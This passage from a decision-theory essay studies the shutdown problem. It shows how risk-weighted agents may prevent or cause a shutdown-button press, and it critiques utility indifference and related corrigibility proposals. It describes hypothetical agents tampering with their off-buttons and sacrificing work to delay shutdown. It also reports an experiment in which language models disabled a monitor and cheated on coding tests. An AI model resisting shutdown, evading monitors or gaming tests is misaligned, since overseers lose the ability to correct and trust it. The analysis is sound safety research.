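The argument so far relies on r always rising. If r were flat between 1 − g and 1 − f, the gain from Prevent would be zero. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak states the formula requiring only that r never fall. This guarantees that a better chance of a good outcome never makes a gamble worse, but it might not make the gamble better.

An agent's r might equal p up to 0.7, stay at 0.7 until p reaches 0.9, and then rise in a straight line to 1. If Leave gives a press probability of 0.3 and Prevent gives 0.1, this agent values both at 110 pages. It therefore has no reason to tamper with the button, and even a tiny loss from doing so would deter it.

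However, r depends only on the size of a probability, not on which event has that probability. Suppose the agent must choose a scanner setting for a fragile ledger, and a successful scan adds 100 pages to its total. One setting works 90% of the time and the other 70%. The agent is indifferent between them, and if using the better setting means losing a single page, it picks the worse one. Eulalie would give up up to 20 pages for the better setting. The First Theorem doesn't apply to the flat function because the function violates Better Chances, which Thornley calls "a precondition for minimally sensible action under uncertainty".

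Choquet expected utility, which assigns weights directly to events, could in principle limit the flat stretch to events involving the button. But the designers would have to specify those events, which is much the same difficulty as training an agent to dislike every form of button manipulation.

The flat stretch also has to cover the probabilities the agent could move between, and the designers may not know how likely the agent thinks a press is or how far it could lower that probability. Outside the stretch, the incentive may be stronger than before. In this example, r has to rise from 0.7 to 1 over the last tenth of the range, so cutting the press probability from 0.1 to zero is worth 30 pages, three times what it is worth to Eulalie.

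Engineers train systems with an objective of this shape. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, study conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average result over a worst fraction of cases. For the worst tenth, the implied r is zero up to 0.9 and then rises in a straight line to 1. An agent that maximised this quantity would gain nothing by cutting the press probability from 0.3 to 0.1. Below 0.1, it would value each further percentage-point cut at 10 pages, ten times as much as Eulalie does.

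The flat part also removes the agent's reason to work. With a press probability of 0.3, the worst tenth of cases are all pressed afternoons with 40 pages, so the agent's score is 40 whether an unpressed afternoon would end on 140 pages or 41. A related problem appears in training because, as Luo and Delage explain, the usual method runs a batch of attempts and learns only from the worst fraction, so the system learns nothing from good attempts. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this "blindness to success". Learning can stop altogether if the results in the worst part of the distribution are all identical and that part is larger than the fraction being averaged. The chance of avoiding this falls exponentially as the identical part grows. Luo and Delage add a term that lets the system learn from every attempt, but it leaves the CVaR objective unchanged, so an agent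 that maximised CVaR would still be indifferent in the same places.

### Maximin and other extremes

Maximin values a lottery at its worst outcome, so its flat stretch is as long as possible, with r at zero for every probability below one. The Hurwicz rule depends only on the worst and best outcomes. Easwaran describes it as an r that equals a constant k for every probability strictly between zero and one. Maximax values a lottery at its best outcome, so its r is one for every probability above zero. The table gives the gain from Prevent under each rule, again with D at 100.

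| Rule | 0.95 to 0.85 | 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (Eulalie) | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| r flat from 0.7 to 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Hurwicz, k = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Maximax | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A maximin agent is indifferent to any change that leaves some chance of a press, however small. If it can rule out a press, it values doing so at 100 pages, even if the chance was only one in a million. An agent that never assigned a press a probability of exactly zero would therefore have no incentive to prevent one, but it would also have no incentive to transcribe anything, because its worst outcome would stay at 40 pages however hard it worked.

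This indifference comes from ignoring every outcome except the worst, and caution alone does not produce it. Easwaran contrasts maximin with leximin, which ranks two lotteries by the worst point at which they differ. An agent following leximin would give up almost all the extra pages it gets on an afternoon when the button isn't pressed to lower the probability of a press from 30% to 29%.

A maximax agent comes closest to leaving the button alone. If Leave gives it any chance of staying on, it gains nothing from Prevent and will reject Prevent if that option makes its best outcome even slightly worse. It would sacrifice something to prevent a press only if the press were otherwise certain. The same rule makes it a very poor archivist, since it would not give up a single page to raise the chance of a successful scan from 1% to 99%.

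## When outcomes are uncertain: risk attitude can reverse the incentive or create one

Rhoda, Eulalie and the risk-seeking agent all want to move the press probability in the same direction if they know how the day will end with and without a press. They can disagree when one of the endings is a gamble. Suppose the scanner develops a fault that may wipe the day's file. If nobody presses the button, the day is equally likely to end with 100 pages or with none (U). If someone presses it, the agent stops with s pages safely stored (P). The figures for this case follow from Buchak's formula and do not come from a published source.

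### A different threshold for preferring shutdown

Eulalie values the coin flip at 50 pages, Rhoda at 25 and the risk-seeking agent at 70.7. Each prefers the pressed outcome if s, the number of pages stored, is above that value. With 30 pages stored, Eulalie wants to carry on and Rhoda wants to stop. With 60, Eulalie wants to stop and the risk-seeking agent wants to carry on.

The disagreement depends on s lying between the worst and best results of carrying on. In the first version of the archive example, a press left the agent with 40 pages, and carrying on gave it 60 or 110. U then stochastically dominated P, so no attitude to risk could have made the agent prefer a press. With the faulty scanner, carrying on can leave the agent with fewer pages than a press would, which makes shutdown the safe option.

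Richard Pettigrew has used the same kind of shift to argue about human extinction. In his example, humanity might have a very long happy future, with a probability of one in 100,000, or an equally long miserable one, with a probability of one in ten million. The miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good, and extinction within a century has a value close to zero by comparison. An expected utility maximiser would pay to make extinction less likely, because the happy future is a hundred times as probable as the miserable one. Pettigrew calculates that an agent with r(p) = pᵏ and k above 1.5 should pay to make extinction *more* likely. Rhoda, for whom k is 2, gives the happy future a weight of one in ten billion and the miserable one a weight about 2,000 times as large. Extinction, like a pressed button, appeals to her because it rules out the worst result. Pettigrew offers the argument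 as a challenge to people who put the far future first, though it could also be a reason to doubt REU.

### Rhoda's least favourite press probability

Rhoda's preference for P over U does not settle what she will do to the button, because tampering usually changes the odds without making either outcome certain. If the press probability is q, she has a chance of (1 + q)/2 of ending with at least s pages and a chance of (1 − q)/2 of ending with 100. Her situation is therefore worth

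((1 + q)/2)² × s + ((1 − q)/2)² × (100 − s),

which simplifies to 25 − (50 − s)q + 25q². With 30 pages stored, this is 25 − 20q + 25q².

| Press probability | Rhoda, s = 30 | Rhoda, s = 25 | Eulalie, s = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 23.25 | 22.75 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 22 | 21 | 46 |
| 0.4 | 21 | 19 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 21.25 | 18.75 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 21 | 34 |
| 1 | 30 | 25 | 30 |

When s = 30, Rhoda prefers a certain press (value 30) to no press (value 25), but she likes most of the probabilities in between less than either. She likes a press probability of 0.4 least, and of any two probabilities she prefers the one farther from 0.4.

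Suppose that Leave gives a press probability of 0.1. If she can lower it to zero (Prevent) or raise it to 0.2 (Cause), she chooses Prevent, because it is worth 25 and Cause is worth 22. If she can press the button herself, Cause is worth 30, so she chooses Cause. Only her degree of control over the button differs between the two cases, since her preference between P and U stays the same. Eulalie, who values each option at 50 − 20q, chooses Prevent both times.

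The dip comes from the way Rhoda weights improvements. When q rises from zero to 0.1, her chance of at least 30 pages rises from 50% to 55%, which is worth 1.6 pages to her, but her chance of the further 70 falls from 50% to 45%, which loses her 3.3. When q rises from 0.9 to 1, her chance of at least 30 pages rises from 95% to 100%. Because those pages become certain, this gains her 2.9. Her chance of the further 70 falls from 5% to zero, but they were already so unlikely that this loses her less than 0.2.

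So she will not try to get the button pressed just because she would like it pressed. If she could also rule out a press, she chooses Cause only when it can raise the probability above 0.8. This threshold falls as more pages are stored, to 0.5 when s is 37.5 and 0.2 when s is 45. If she can tamper only very slightly with a button that people almost never press, she switches from Prevent to Cause close to Eulalie's switching point of 50 stored pages. This holds for any smooth, steadily rising r when U has two possible outcomes and P is a sure amount between them, because as q increases from 0, the value of the situation at first rises if s is above EU(U) and falls if s is below it. In cases like this one, risk aversion reverses the incentive only if the agent has a lot of control over the button or people press it fairly often.

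With 25 pages stored, Rhoda has no preference between P and U. Eulalie would have none with 50 pages stored, and would then have no reason to touch the button, but Rhoda does have one. At a press probability of 0.5, her situation is worth 18.75 pages to her, and it would be worth 25 if she knew whether the button would be pressed. She would accept a penalty of up to 6.25 pages on every outcome to make either a press or no press certain, and does not care which. This incentive comes from her attitude to risk, not from a preference between the outcomes. It is weak if she has little influence, since moving the probability from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6 gains her only a quarter of a page.

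### The risk-seeking agent's favourite press probability

For the risk-seeking agent, the squares in the formula become square roots, and the curve has a peak where Rhoda's has a dip. With 60 pages stored, the agent's situation is worth

60 × √((1 + q)/2) + 40 × √((1 − q)/2).

This value is 70.7 if nobody will press the button and 60 if someone certainly will, so the agent prefers U to P. But the value is highest, at 72.1, when q is 5/13 (about 0.385). The agent then has a better chance of avoiding zero than under U, and still has about a 31% chance of reaching 100. It may therefore try to get its button pressed even though it would rather carry on than shut down.

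| Press probability under Prevent, Leave, Cause | Prevent | Leave | Cause | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.4 | 70.7 | 71.3 | 72.1 | Causes |
| 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 | 72.1 | 69.6 | 67.4 | Prevents |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 71.8 | 72.1 | 71.6 | Leaves |
| 0, 0.1, 1 | 70.7 | 71.3 | 60 | Leaves |

In the last two rows the agent leaves the button alone, as its designers want, but they would not be reassured, because it does so only when each form of tampering would take it to a worse point on the curve. In the last row, for example, Cause overshoots the best probability of a press. If the agent could fine-tune that probability, it would leave the button alone only when people were already pressing it five times in thirteen. If they then changed how often they pressed it, the agent would have a reason to tamper to restore that rate.

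In this example, moving from no chance of a press to the peak is worth only 1.4 pages, so a penalty of two pages on every outcome would deter the agent. The gain is larger when the agent is indifferent between P and U, with about 70.7 pages stored. In that case, Rhoda would accept a penalty to make it certain whether the button is pressed, while the risk-seeking agent would accept a penalty of nearly six pages to move from certainty either way to a 71% chance of a press.

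An agent like this may also want to choose at random. Machina (1985), in *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*, pointed out that someone with fixed preferences can still choose unpredictably if they like mixtures of lotteries, because a random choice between two lotteries is a mixture of them. With full control of the button and 60 pages stored, the risk-seeking agent would press it with probability 5/13. Whether the button was pressed would then depend on the agent's randomization and would convey no information from the archivists.

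In his work on training agents that are neutral about when they shut down, Thornley defines an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it chooses between them stochastically. The risk-seeking agent would meet this definition for P and U, but it is not neutral, because it would give something up to get the odds it likes. A test for neutrality based on this definition would therefore also have to check whether the agent gives something up to change the probability of shutdown.

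### Why one agent dislikes mixtures and the other likes them

The dip and the peak are examples of a general fact about REU. Setting the press probability to q mixes P and U, so the chance of reaching any given number of pages is q times the chance under P plus 1 − q times the chance under U. If r is convex, r of an average is at most the average of the r's. The REU of the mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of the REUs of P and U, so the mixture cannot be better than both. If r is concave, the inequality is reversed, and the mixture cannot be worse than both.

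Wakker proved the harder converse in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion* (1994). If an agent that follows rank-dependent utility, the economists' version of REU, never prefers a mixture to both of its ingredients, its r must be convex. If it never ranks a mixture below both, its r must be concave. If every mixture falls between its ingredients in value, r must be a straight line, and the agent maximises expected utility. Yang later proved the result in a thesis without assuming that r or the utility function is continuous, as long as the agent ranks at least three outcomes differently. With only two outcomes, shifting probability towards the better one always helps, so even a strongly convex r produces no dip. The disagreements in this case therefore do not arise when P and U are both known outcomes.

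The press probability of Leave always lies between those of Prevent and Cause. For an agent with convex r, the value of Leave is therefore at most an average of the other two values, so one of them must be at least as good. For Rhoda, the better of the two is *strictly* better than Leave, and she tampers whenever tampering doesn't itself reduce her utility, unless P and U give exactly the same chance of reaching each level of utility. Eulalie leaves the button alone whenever P and U have equal expected utility, however different they are in other ways. Making Rhoda indifferent between P and U, as utility indifference attempts, would not be enough to make her do the same.

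Economists have generally looked more favorably on a dislike of mixtures than on a liking for them. Yang reports that studies find the dislike more often, and Sarver (2018), in *Dynamic Mixture-Averse Preferences*, made it the main axiom of a model of decisions over time. Green (1987), in *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, argued that it also protects against exploitation. He imagined an outsider who knows an agent's preferences, divides a gamble into stages, and offers swaps between them. The outsider can lead the agent from some sure amount to a lottery that is stochastically dominated by that amount if and only if the agent sometimes prefers a mixture to both of its ingredients.

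For example, suppose the risk-seeking agent has 72 pages for certain. The outsider offers to replace them with the mixture at the peak of the agent's curve, which gives 60 pages with probability 5/13 and the coin flip otherwise. The agent accepts because it values the mixture at 72.1. It then learns which of the two it has. If it has the 60 pages, it keeps them. If it has the coin flip, which it values at 70.7, it trades the flip for a certain 71. It ends with either 60 or 71 pages, fewer than the 72 it started with.

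Rhoda cannot be exploited in this way if she starts from a sure amount. But Green also proved that every agent who departs from expected utility theory can be exploited from *some* risky starting position, so her protection is only partial. The trait that protects her also guarantees that she will tamper with a shutdown button when she loses nothing by doing so.

### The First Theorem and the conditions REU agents break

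Rhoda with 30 pages stored prefers P and sometimes chooses Prevent. The risk-seeking agent with 60 stored prefers U and sometimes chooses Cause. Thornley's First Theorem rules out both patterns for any agent that meets its six conditions, so each of these agents must violate at least one of them:

1. *Option Set Independence*: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
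2. *Backward Induction*: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses this to work out what lottery each present action gives it.
3. *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: the agent does not care, for its own sake, whether it tampered.
4. *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: if the agent is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, it does not mind probability moving from one part to the other.
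5. *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
6. *Better Chances*: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers shifting probability from Y to X.

REU gives every lottery a single number that depends only on its own outcomes and probabilities, so REU agents satisfy Option Set Independence and Transitivity. The archive agent cares only about pages, so it satisfies the condition about attempted manipulation. An REU agent can also satisfy Backward Induction, which concerns planning, but it need not.

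The other two conditions fail. With 25 pages stored, Rhoda is indifferent between P and U, but she values a 30% chance of a press at 19.75 pages and a 50% chance at 18.75. She is therefore not indifferent to shifting probability between them, which violates the fourth condition. With 30 stored, she prefers P to U but would rather have no chance of a press than a 20% chance, which violates Better Chances. Wakker's result implies that these failures are not specific to r(p) = p². If either condition held for every pair of lotteries, the value of each mixture would have to fall between the values of the lotteries mixed. Among REU agents, only expected utility maximisers meet that requirement.

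Only the failure of Better Chances matters here. In the appendix to his paper, Thornley uses the fourth condition to show that the agent is indifferent between, for example, the pressed lottery that follows Prevent and the one that follows Leave. Those lotteries contain the same numbers of pages with the same probabilities, so every REU agent is indifferent between them even without the condition. The rest of the proof needs Better Chances to get from a preference between P and U to a preference between actions, and that step fails for Rhoda and the risk-seeking agent.

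### Does a sensible agent need Better Chances?

Thornley's view that minimally sensible action requires Better Chances is convincing when the outcomes are known, since the agent with a flat stretch in its risk function was a poor archivist. Rhoda, by contrast, always wants a better chance of a known better outcome and never picks a stochastically dominated lottery. She departs from Better Chances only when at least one of the two things she might get is a gamble and neither dominates the other.

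Even there, her choices can look strange. Raising the press probability from zero to 0.2 leaves her with U in 80% of cases and replaces U with P in the other 20%. With 30 pages stored, she prefers P to U, yet she counts the change as a loss of three pages. This again violates Ahmed's event-wise dominance, and Buchak's reply to him applies here too. Within that 20%, half the cases go from zero pages to 30 and half go from 100 to 30. Whether this is an improvement for her depends on the overall probabilities of her possible outcomes, and so on the other 80% of cases.

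*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) supports Buchak's side of this dispute. Separability requires that an agent be able to value one part of a gamble without looking at the rest, and Better Chances requires something similar. The paper argues that the best case for needing separable preferences as a means to one's ends is that agents who lack them do badly by their own standards in some choices over time. It replies that an agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects may themselves be part of what it values. If so, doing badly as measured by outcomes alone does not show that the agent has failed to pursue its ends.

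It seems that a useful agent needs to respect dominance but does not need to satisfy Better Chances in full. This addresses whether a useful agent could violate each condition, but Thornley also asks whether doing so would help to keep the agent shutdownable. Rhoda's violation does not help, because it can change the direction in which she tampers and it removes the ties that would have kept her from tampering. The risk-seeking agent's violation helps only when the probability of a press is near a value that depends on how many pages are stored, and designers would have no reason to choose that value.

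### Valuing each branch separately

A risk-weighted agent can satisfy Better Chances if it calculates in stages. It first replaces each branch with its sure equivalent, the guaranteed number of pages it values as much as that branch, and then applies the REU formula to those two numbers. With 30 pages stored, a staged version of Rhoda replaces the coin flip with 25 pages and leaves P at 30. The value of her situation is then 25 + 5q², which increases with q, so she always chooses Cause. With 25 pages stored, the value is 25 at every press probability, so she has no incentive to tamper. A staged risk-seeking agent with 60 pages stored always chooses Prevent.

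The First Theorem's conclusion holds again for these agents, and risk attitude matters only in the ways it does when outcomes are known. It still determines which outcome the agent prefers, because the sure equivalents depend on the risk function r. For example, Staged Rhoda would cause a button press that Eulalie would prevent.

However, the staged calculation gives different answers depending on how the agent divides the same uncertainty into stages. At a press probability of 0.2 with 30 pages stored, the standard formula gives 22 and staged Rhoda gets 25.2. If she considered the scanner first and the button second, she would get 19.6, although every outcome has the same probability as before. The curve would also dip again, with its lowest point at about 0.44. This order might even be the natural one if the fault is already in the scanner when the agent chooses. Designers using the staged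 method would have to ensure that the agent always treated the press as the earlier stage.

### The Second and Third Theorems

Risk-weighting breaks the link between preference and action in the First Theorem, but it does not affect Thornley's other two theorems. The Second Theorem concerns how often an agent lacks a preference about shutdown. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and *Completeness*, which means that for any two lotteries the agent likes at least one as much as the other. If such an agent lacks a preference between X and Y, it must be indifferent, and anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y. Even a slight improvement to either option therefore gives it a preference. REU agents satisfy all three conditions because REU assigns each lottery a single number.

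Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can have a short life or a long one, and discovers between zero and five facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer among lives of the same length. There are 36 pairs of one short life and one long life. The agent can be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, so it can be indifferent in at most six pairs and must have a preference in at least 30. Making r convex or concave doesn't change this count, because no life in the example involves risk.

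The Third Theorem concerns sacrifices made earlier to influence the button later. It adds a fourth condition, *Pareto Indifference*, under which two courses of events are equally good if they have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown. The theorem then applies to any agent willing to give up some utility now for enough utility later. Suppose the fact-finding agent prefers 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first, and sees no value in an extra step that produces nothing. It must then prefer finding no facts at first and 101 later to finding 50 and shutting down at once, so it would forgo 50 facts to postpone its shutdown. By a parallel argument, an agent that preferred to shut down would make sacrifices to bring shutdown about.

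Rhoda, Eulalie and the risk-seeking agent can make different choices only if the sacrifice might not work. Suppose an agent that gives up the 50 facts has a 60% chance of staying on to discover the 101 and otherwise ends with nothing. The attempt is worth 60.6 facts to Eulalie and 78.2 to the risk-seeking agent, so both would make it. It is worth 36.4 to Rhoda, so she takes her 50 facts and lets the shutdown happen.

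Thornley later called the exact tie that these theorems allow a "knife edge". His proposal to train agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length avoids the tie by giving up Completeness. An agent that follows Buchak's formula can't do this, because the formula ranks every pair of lotteries. With 25 pages stored, Rhoda is exactly at the tie, and at even odds of a press she would still accept a six-page penalty to escape it.

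## Compensating the agent for being shut down

One of the oldest proposals for the shutdown problem is to make the agent indifferent between a pressed and an unpressed button. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI if it turns against people. A capable AI would first disable the explosives or stop the person. Armstrong suggested changing the AI's utility function so that it valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on. It would then have no reason to interfere with the detonator, and its designers would not need to understand the rest of its goals.

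Soares and colleagues built this idea into their model of the off-button. The agent has one utility function for normal work and another for shutting down properly. It takes a first action, a, and then sees whether anyone has pressed the button. If nobody has, it uses its normal utility function. If somebody has, it uses its shutdown utility plus a correction,

f(a) = E[normal utility | no press, a] − E[shutdown utility | press, a].

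The first term adds the utility the agent expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, so it gains nothing by changing the odds of a press. The correction is already fixed when the button is pressed, so it doesn't affect what the agent does next, which is to shut down.

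With the faulty scanner, an afternoon without a press yields either 0 or 100 pages with equal probability, an average of 50. If a press leaves 30 pages stored, Eulalie's correction is 50 − 30 = 20. The pressed outcome is then worth a sure 50, and her situation is worth the same whatever the probability of a press.

### Why the correction fails for Rhoda

Armstrong's proof requires the value of the whole situation to equal the sum of its branches' values, each weighted by its probability. This is true of expected utility but not of REU. The results below for Rhoda and the risk-seeking agent follow from Buchak's formula and do not come from a published source.

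At press probability q, the agent has a chance of (1 + q)/2 of getting at least 50 pages and a chance of (1 − q)/2 of getting 100. Rhoda's situation is worth

50 × ((1 + q)/2)² + 50 × ((1 − q)/2)² = 25 + 25q².

| Press probability | Rhoda | Eulalie | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 | 70.7 |
| 0.1 | 25.25 | 50 | 70.6 |
| 0.5 | 31.25 | 50 | 68.3 |
| 0.8 | 41 | 50 | 63.2 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

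Rhoda now always chooses Cause, and the risk-seeking agent always chooses Prevent. The correction has made Rhoda worse. Without it, she would sometimes have tried to prevent a press, and would have sought one only if she could make it likely enough. Now she wants to make a press more likely whatever the starting probability. If people would press the button one time in ten, she would give up almost 25 pages to press it herself.

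Making P and U equal in REU instead of expected utility does not solve the problem. For Rhoda, it means reducing the pressed outcome to 25 pages, which restores the tie at which she dislikes every press probability between zero and one.

### The condition that does work

If P and U stay fixed, an agent whose r is strictly convex, like Rhoda's, or strictly concave is indifferent to the press probability exactly when P and U give the same probability distribution over utilities.

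To prove this, list every utility that can occur under P or U, from the lowest, v₀, to the highest, vₙ. For each vᵢ above the lowest, let Pᵢ and Uᵢ be the chances of getting at least vᵢ under P and under U. The agent's situation is worth

V(q) = v₀ + Σ r(qPᵢ + (1 − q)Uᵢ) × (vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over i from 1 to n. If the distributions are the same, Pᵢ = Uᵢ for every i. The q then drops out, and V is constant.

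If the distributions differ, then Pᵢ and Uᵢ differ for at least one i. Strict convexity means that r of an average of two different probabilities is less than the average of the two r's. So for that i, and any q strictly between 0 and 1,

r(qPᵢ + (1 − q)Uᵢ) < q × r(Pᵢ) + (1 − q) × r(Uᵢ).

For every other i, the left side is at most equal to the right. Multiplying by the gaps between utilities, which are all positive, and adding up gives

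V(q) < q × V(1) + (1 − q) × V(0).

If the agent were indifferent to the press probability, V(q), V(1) and V(0) would be equal, and the inequality would imply that their common value is less than itself, a contradiction. So the agent is not indifferent. If r is strictly concave, the inequality is reversed and leads to the same contradiction.

The argument applies to any three press probabilities, so neither kind of agent can be indifferent between all three of Prevent, Leave and Cause unless the distributions match. Either kind can be indifferent between two of them. For example, with 25 pages stored, Rhoda values a 30% chance of a press and a 70% chance equally.

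The proof does not cover an r that is convex in one range and concave in another, because some terms may bend up while others bend down, and they can cancel. Take r(p) = 3p² − 2p³, which is convex up to one half and concave after that. If two probabilities add up to one, so do their weights. The chances of getting at least 50 pages and of getting 100 always add up to one here, so the agent's situation is worth exactly 50 at every press probability. Eulalie's correction therefore works for this agent, even though P is certain and U is a gamble, but only because the scanner has a 50% chance of working. If that chance were 60%, the pressed outcome would have to be worth 64.8 for a certain press and a certain non-press to be worth the same, and an even chance of a press would then be worth 65.7.

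Matching the distributions works for any r, so the designers don't need to know the agent's attitude to risk. In the example, they could flip a coin, adding 70 to the 30 stored pages on heads and taking away 30 on tails. The average correction is still 20, but P is now a coin flip between 0 and 100, like U. At every press probability, the situation is worth 25 to Rhoda, 50 to Eulalie and 70.7 to the risk-seeking agent. Any loss from tampering, however small, then deters all three, because tampering would leave them with a stochastically dominated lottery.

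Designers can get around the theorem if the correction can change with the press probability, q. Rhoda is indifferent if the pressed outcome is worth 50 − 25q pages, because the change in the correction exactly cancels the curve. The risk-seeking agent needs an amount that rises from about 50 when a press is very unlikely to 70.7 when it is certain. To use this method, designers would have to know r exactly, as well as the agent's own estimate of q after each possible action.

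### Could a designer meet the condition?

If both outcomes are certain, adding one number to the pressed outcome can make every REU agent indifferent. The repaired scanner gives 40 pages after a press and 140 otherwise, so that number is 100. When the outcomes are uncertain, adding one number shifts the whole pressed lottery without changing its shape. If the two lotteries have different shapes, the designers must know how likely the agent thinks each level of utility is. Soares and colleagues were already worried that designers may not know the average utility when they build the agent, and that it can change suddenly if, say, the agent wins the lottery. Recalculating the correction as the agent acts and learns deals with this for Eulalie, but for Rhoda the correction would have to track a whole distribution.

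*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a construction that might do this without anyone writing the distribution down. The button sends a signal along a wire, and a random event very occasionally blocks it. Every possible world in which the signal gets through has a twin that is the same except that the event blocks the signal. The designers give each world in which the signal gets through the utility of its twin. If the archive agent's button is pressed, the agent is then credited with the pages it would otherwise have finished, which is 100 if the scanner would have worked and 0 if not. As long as the random event is independent of the scanner, the two branches have the same distribution, so this version works for Rhoda too. Armstrong also gives a version that corrects only the average, which he says may be easier in practice, but it fails for Rhoda.

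In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) has the agent compute the correction itself when the button is pressed. His example is an agent that runs a car factory and can lobby people to press the button earlier or later. He first set by hand the reward for building electric cars after the press. At 1.5 per car the simulated agent lobbied for a later press, at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one, and at 2 it did not lobby. When the agent computed the correction itself, the lobbying stopped without any tuning.

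Holtman concedes that his agent is too willing to gamble, since it would accept a 25.0001% chance of quadrupling car production even if losing meant producing nothing. He asserts without proof that an agent which discounts unpredictable results "could be modeled and proved corrigible too". That claim is false of Rhoda if the correction is a single number fixed in advance, whether it matches expected utilities or REUs. It could be true of the staged version of Rhoda, who values each branch separately and is indifferent when the pressed outcome is worth 25 pages. Holtman's agent also values the future step by step, so a staged agent may be the risk-weighted agent most similar to his.

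Another way to meet the condition is to remove the uncertainty from the agent's reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes an agent that cares only about its immediate reward, which it receives as soon as it chooses an action. The reward is the agent's prediction of how well that action would serve its original goal if the agent refused every shutdown request, plus a small bonus for accepting requests. A later button press can't change this reward, so P and U are the same certain value and r makes no difference.

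This also removes Rhoda's caution about everything else. All her options now have certain rewards, so if the predictions are averages, she chooses the same actions as Eulalie. To keep her cautious, the designers would have to put the risk-weighting into the predictions.

Hudson tested a version of this on three language models by describing the goal in the prompt. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they had been warned that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%, though they still cheated about as often. The result suggests that models can follow such an instruction, but it provides little evidence about whether training would instil the goal.

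### Defects that remain

Soares and colleagues found several faults in utility indifference that are unrelated to attitudes to risk. One is that the agent has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose it will get 10 units of utility if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Before the toss, it can build an arm that presses the button on tails. An unpressed button then means heads, so the correction raises the pressed branch to 10 as well. The agent now expects 10 however the coin lands, which is 5 more than it would expect if it just watched.

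Matching the distributions in this conditional way makes the problem worse in Rhoda's case. She values watching the coin at 2.5, so she gains 7.5 from the arm, while the risk-seeking agent gains only 2.9. The theorem above does not rule this out, because it assumes that tampering changes only the probability of a press, whereas the arm also changes *when* the press happens.

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might help, and Armstrong's twin worlds provide it. The twin of a world with tails and a press is a world with tails and a blocked signal, which is worth nothing, so the agent gains nothing from the arm, whatever the agent's r. Holtman's correction also passed a simulated version of this test. An agent with the older kind of correction built the arm and gambled on doubling its output or losing it all, even when its chance of winning was 30%. An agent with Holtman's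 correction refused any gamble with less than an even chance.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate a counterfactual method with a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. If the robot is rewarded for both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband. If its reward for drinks depends instead on whether the customer *would* have had a wristband if the robot had always checked ID, it gives wristbands only to people it believes are old enough. They warn that this method is unsuitable when people want the event itself to give them real control, as with an off-button, and offer a second method that relies on events the robot cannot influence.

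The agent also will not give up anything to keep itself easy to shut down. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it will not accept even a tiny loss in its normal work to make the machines stop safely after the button is pressed, because the correction compensates it however badly the shutdown goes. Matching the whole distribution does not help, because this cancels the difference between a good shutdown and a bad one just as completely. Hudson adds a penalty for creating agents that resist correction, but assumes a known list of the actions that would create them. Holtman attributes part of the problem to models that place the agent's reward function outside the world, where nothing can alter it. He proves that his own design meets all five original requirements, but only in universes without forces strong enough to break its safeguards.

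Indifference doesn't give the agent a reason to protect the button either. Armstrong notes that the agent may dismantle it for raw materials. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that in a simple version of the scheme, a trivial benefit is enough to make the agent avoid its button. If the agent is exactly indifferent at all times, its choice is undefined, and if people break every tie, it defers to them whenever it could affect the chance of shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes stable indifference as an unsolved design problem, and mentions Thornley's incomplete preferences as another way to achieve neutrality.

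Finally, someone has to define what counts as a proper shutdown. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that has started constructing a building. Stopping all its machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while taking the building down safely could keep parts of the agent running for days. Changing the size of the correction or the shape of r doesn't help define a proper shutdown.

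## Deferring to a human who may be wrong

Utility indifference gives the agent compensating utility when it is shut down. Another approach makes the agent unsure what people want, so a button press is evidence that its plan was bad and gives it a reason to allow the shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that an expected utility maximiser of this kind never has a reason to disable its switch if the person holding it always judges correctly. Whether a risk-weighted agent would also defer, and how many human mistakes it would tolerate, depends on which of its options could lead to the worst outcomes.

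### The Off-Switch Game

A robot is considering an action that would give a human utility U. Its goal is to maximise her utility, but it does not know U. It can act at once without asking her, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting. She then either approves, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0. If she is rational, she approves exactly when U is at least 0.

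Neth illustrates the game with an example from Stuart Russell. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a traveller, and thinks the utility to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If the assistant asks first, she approves with 60% probability, and the bookings she approves have an average utility of 30, so asking has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18. An assistant that maximizes expected utility therefore asks.

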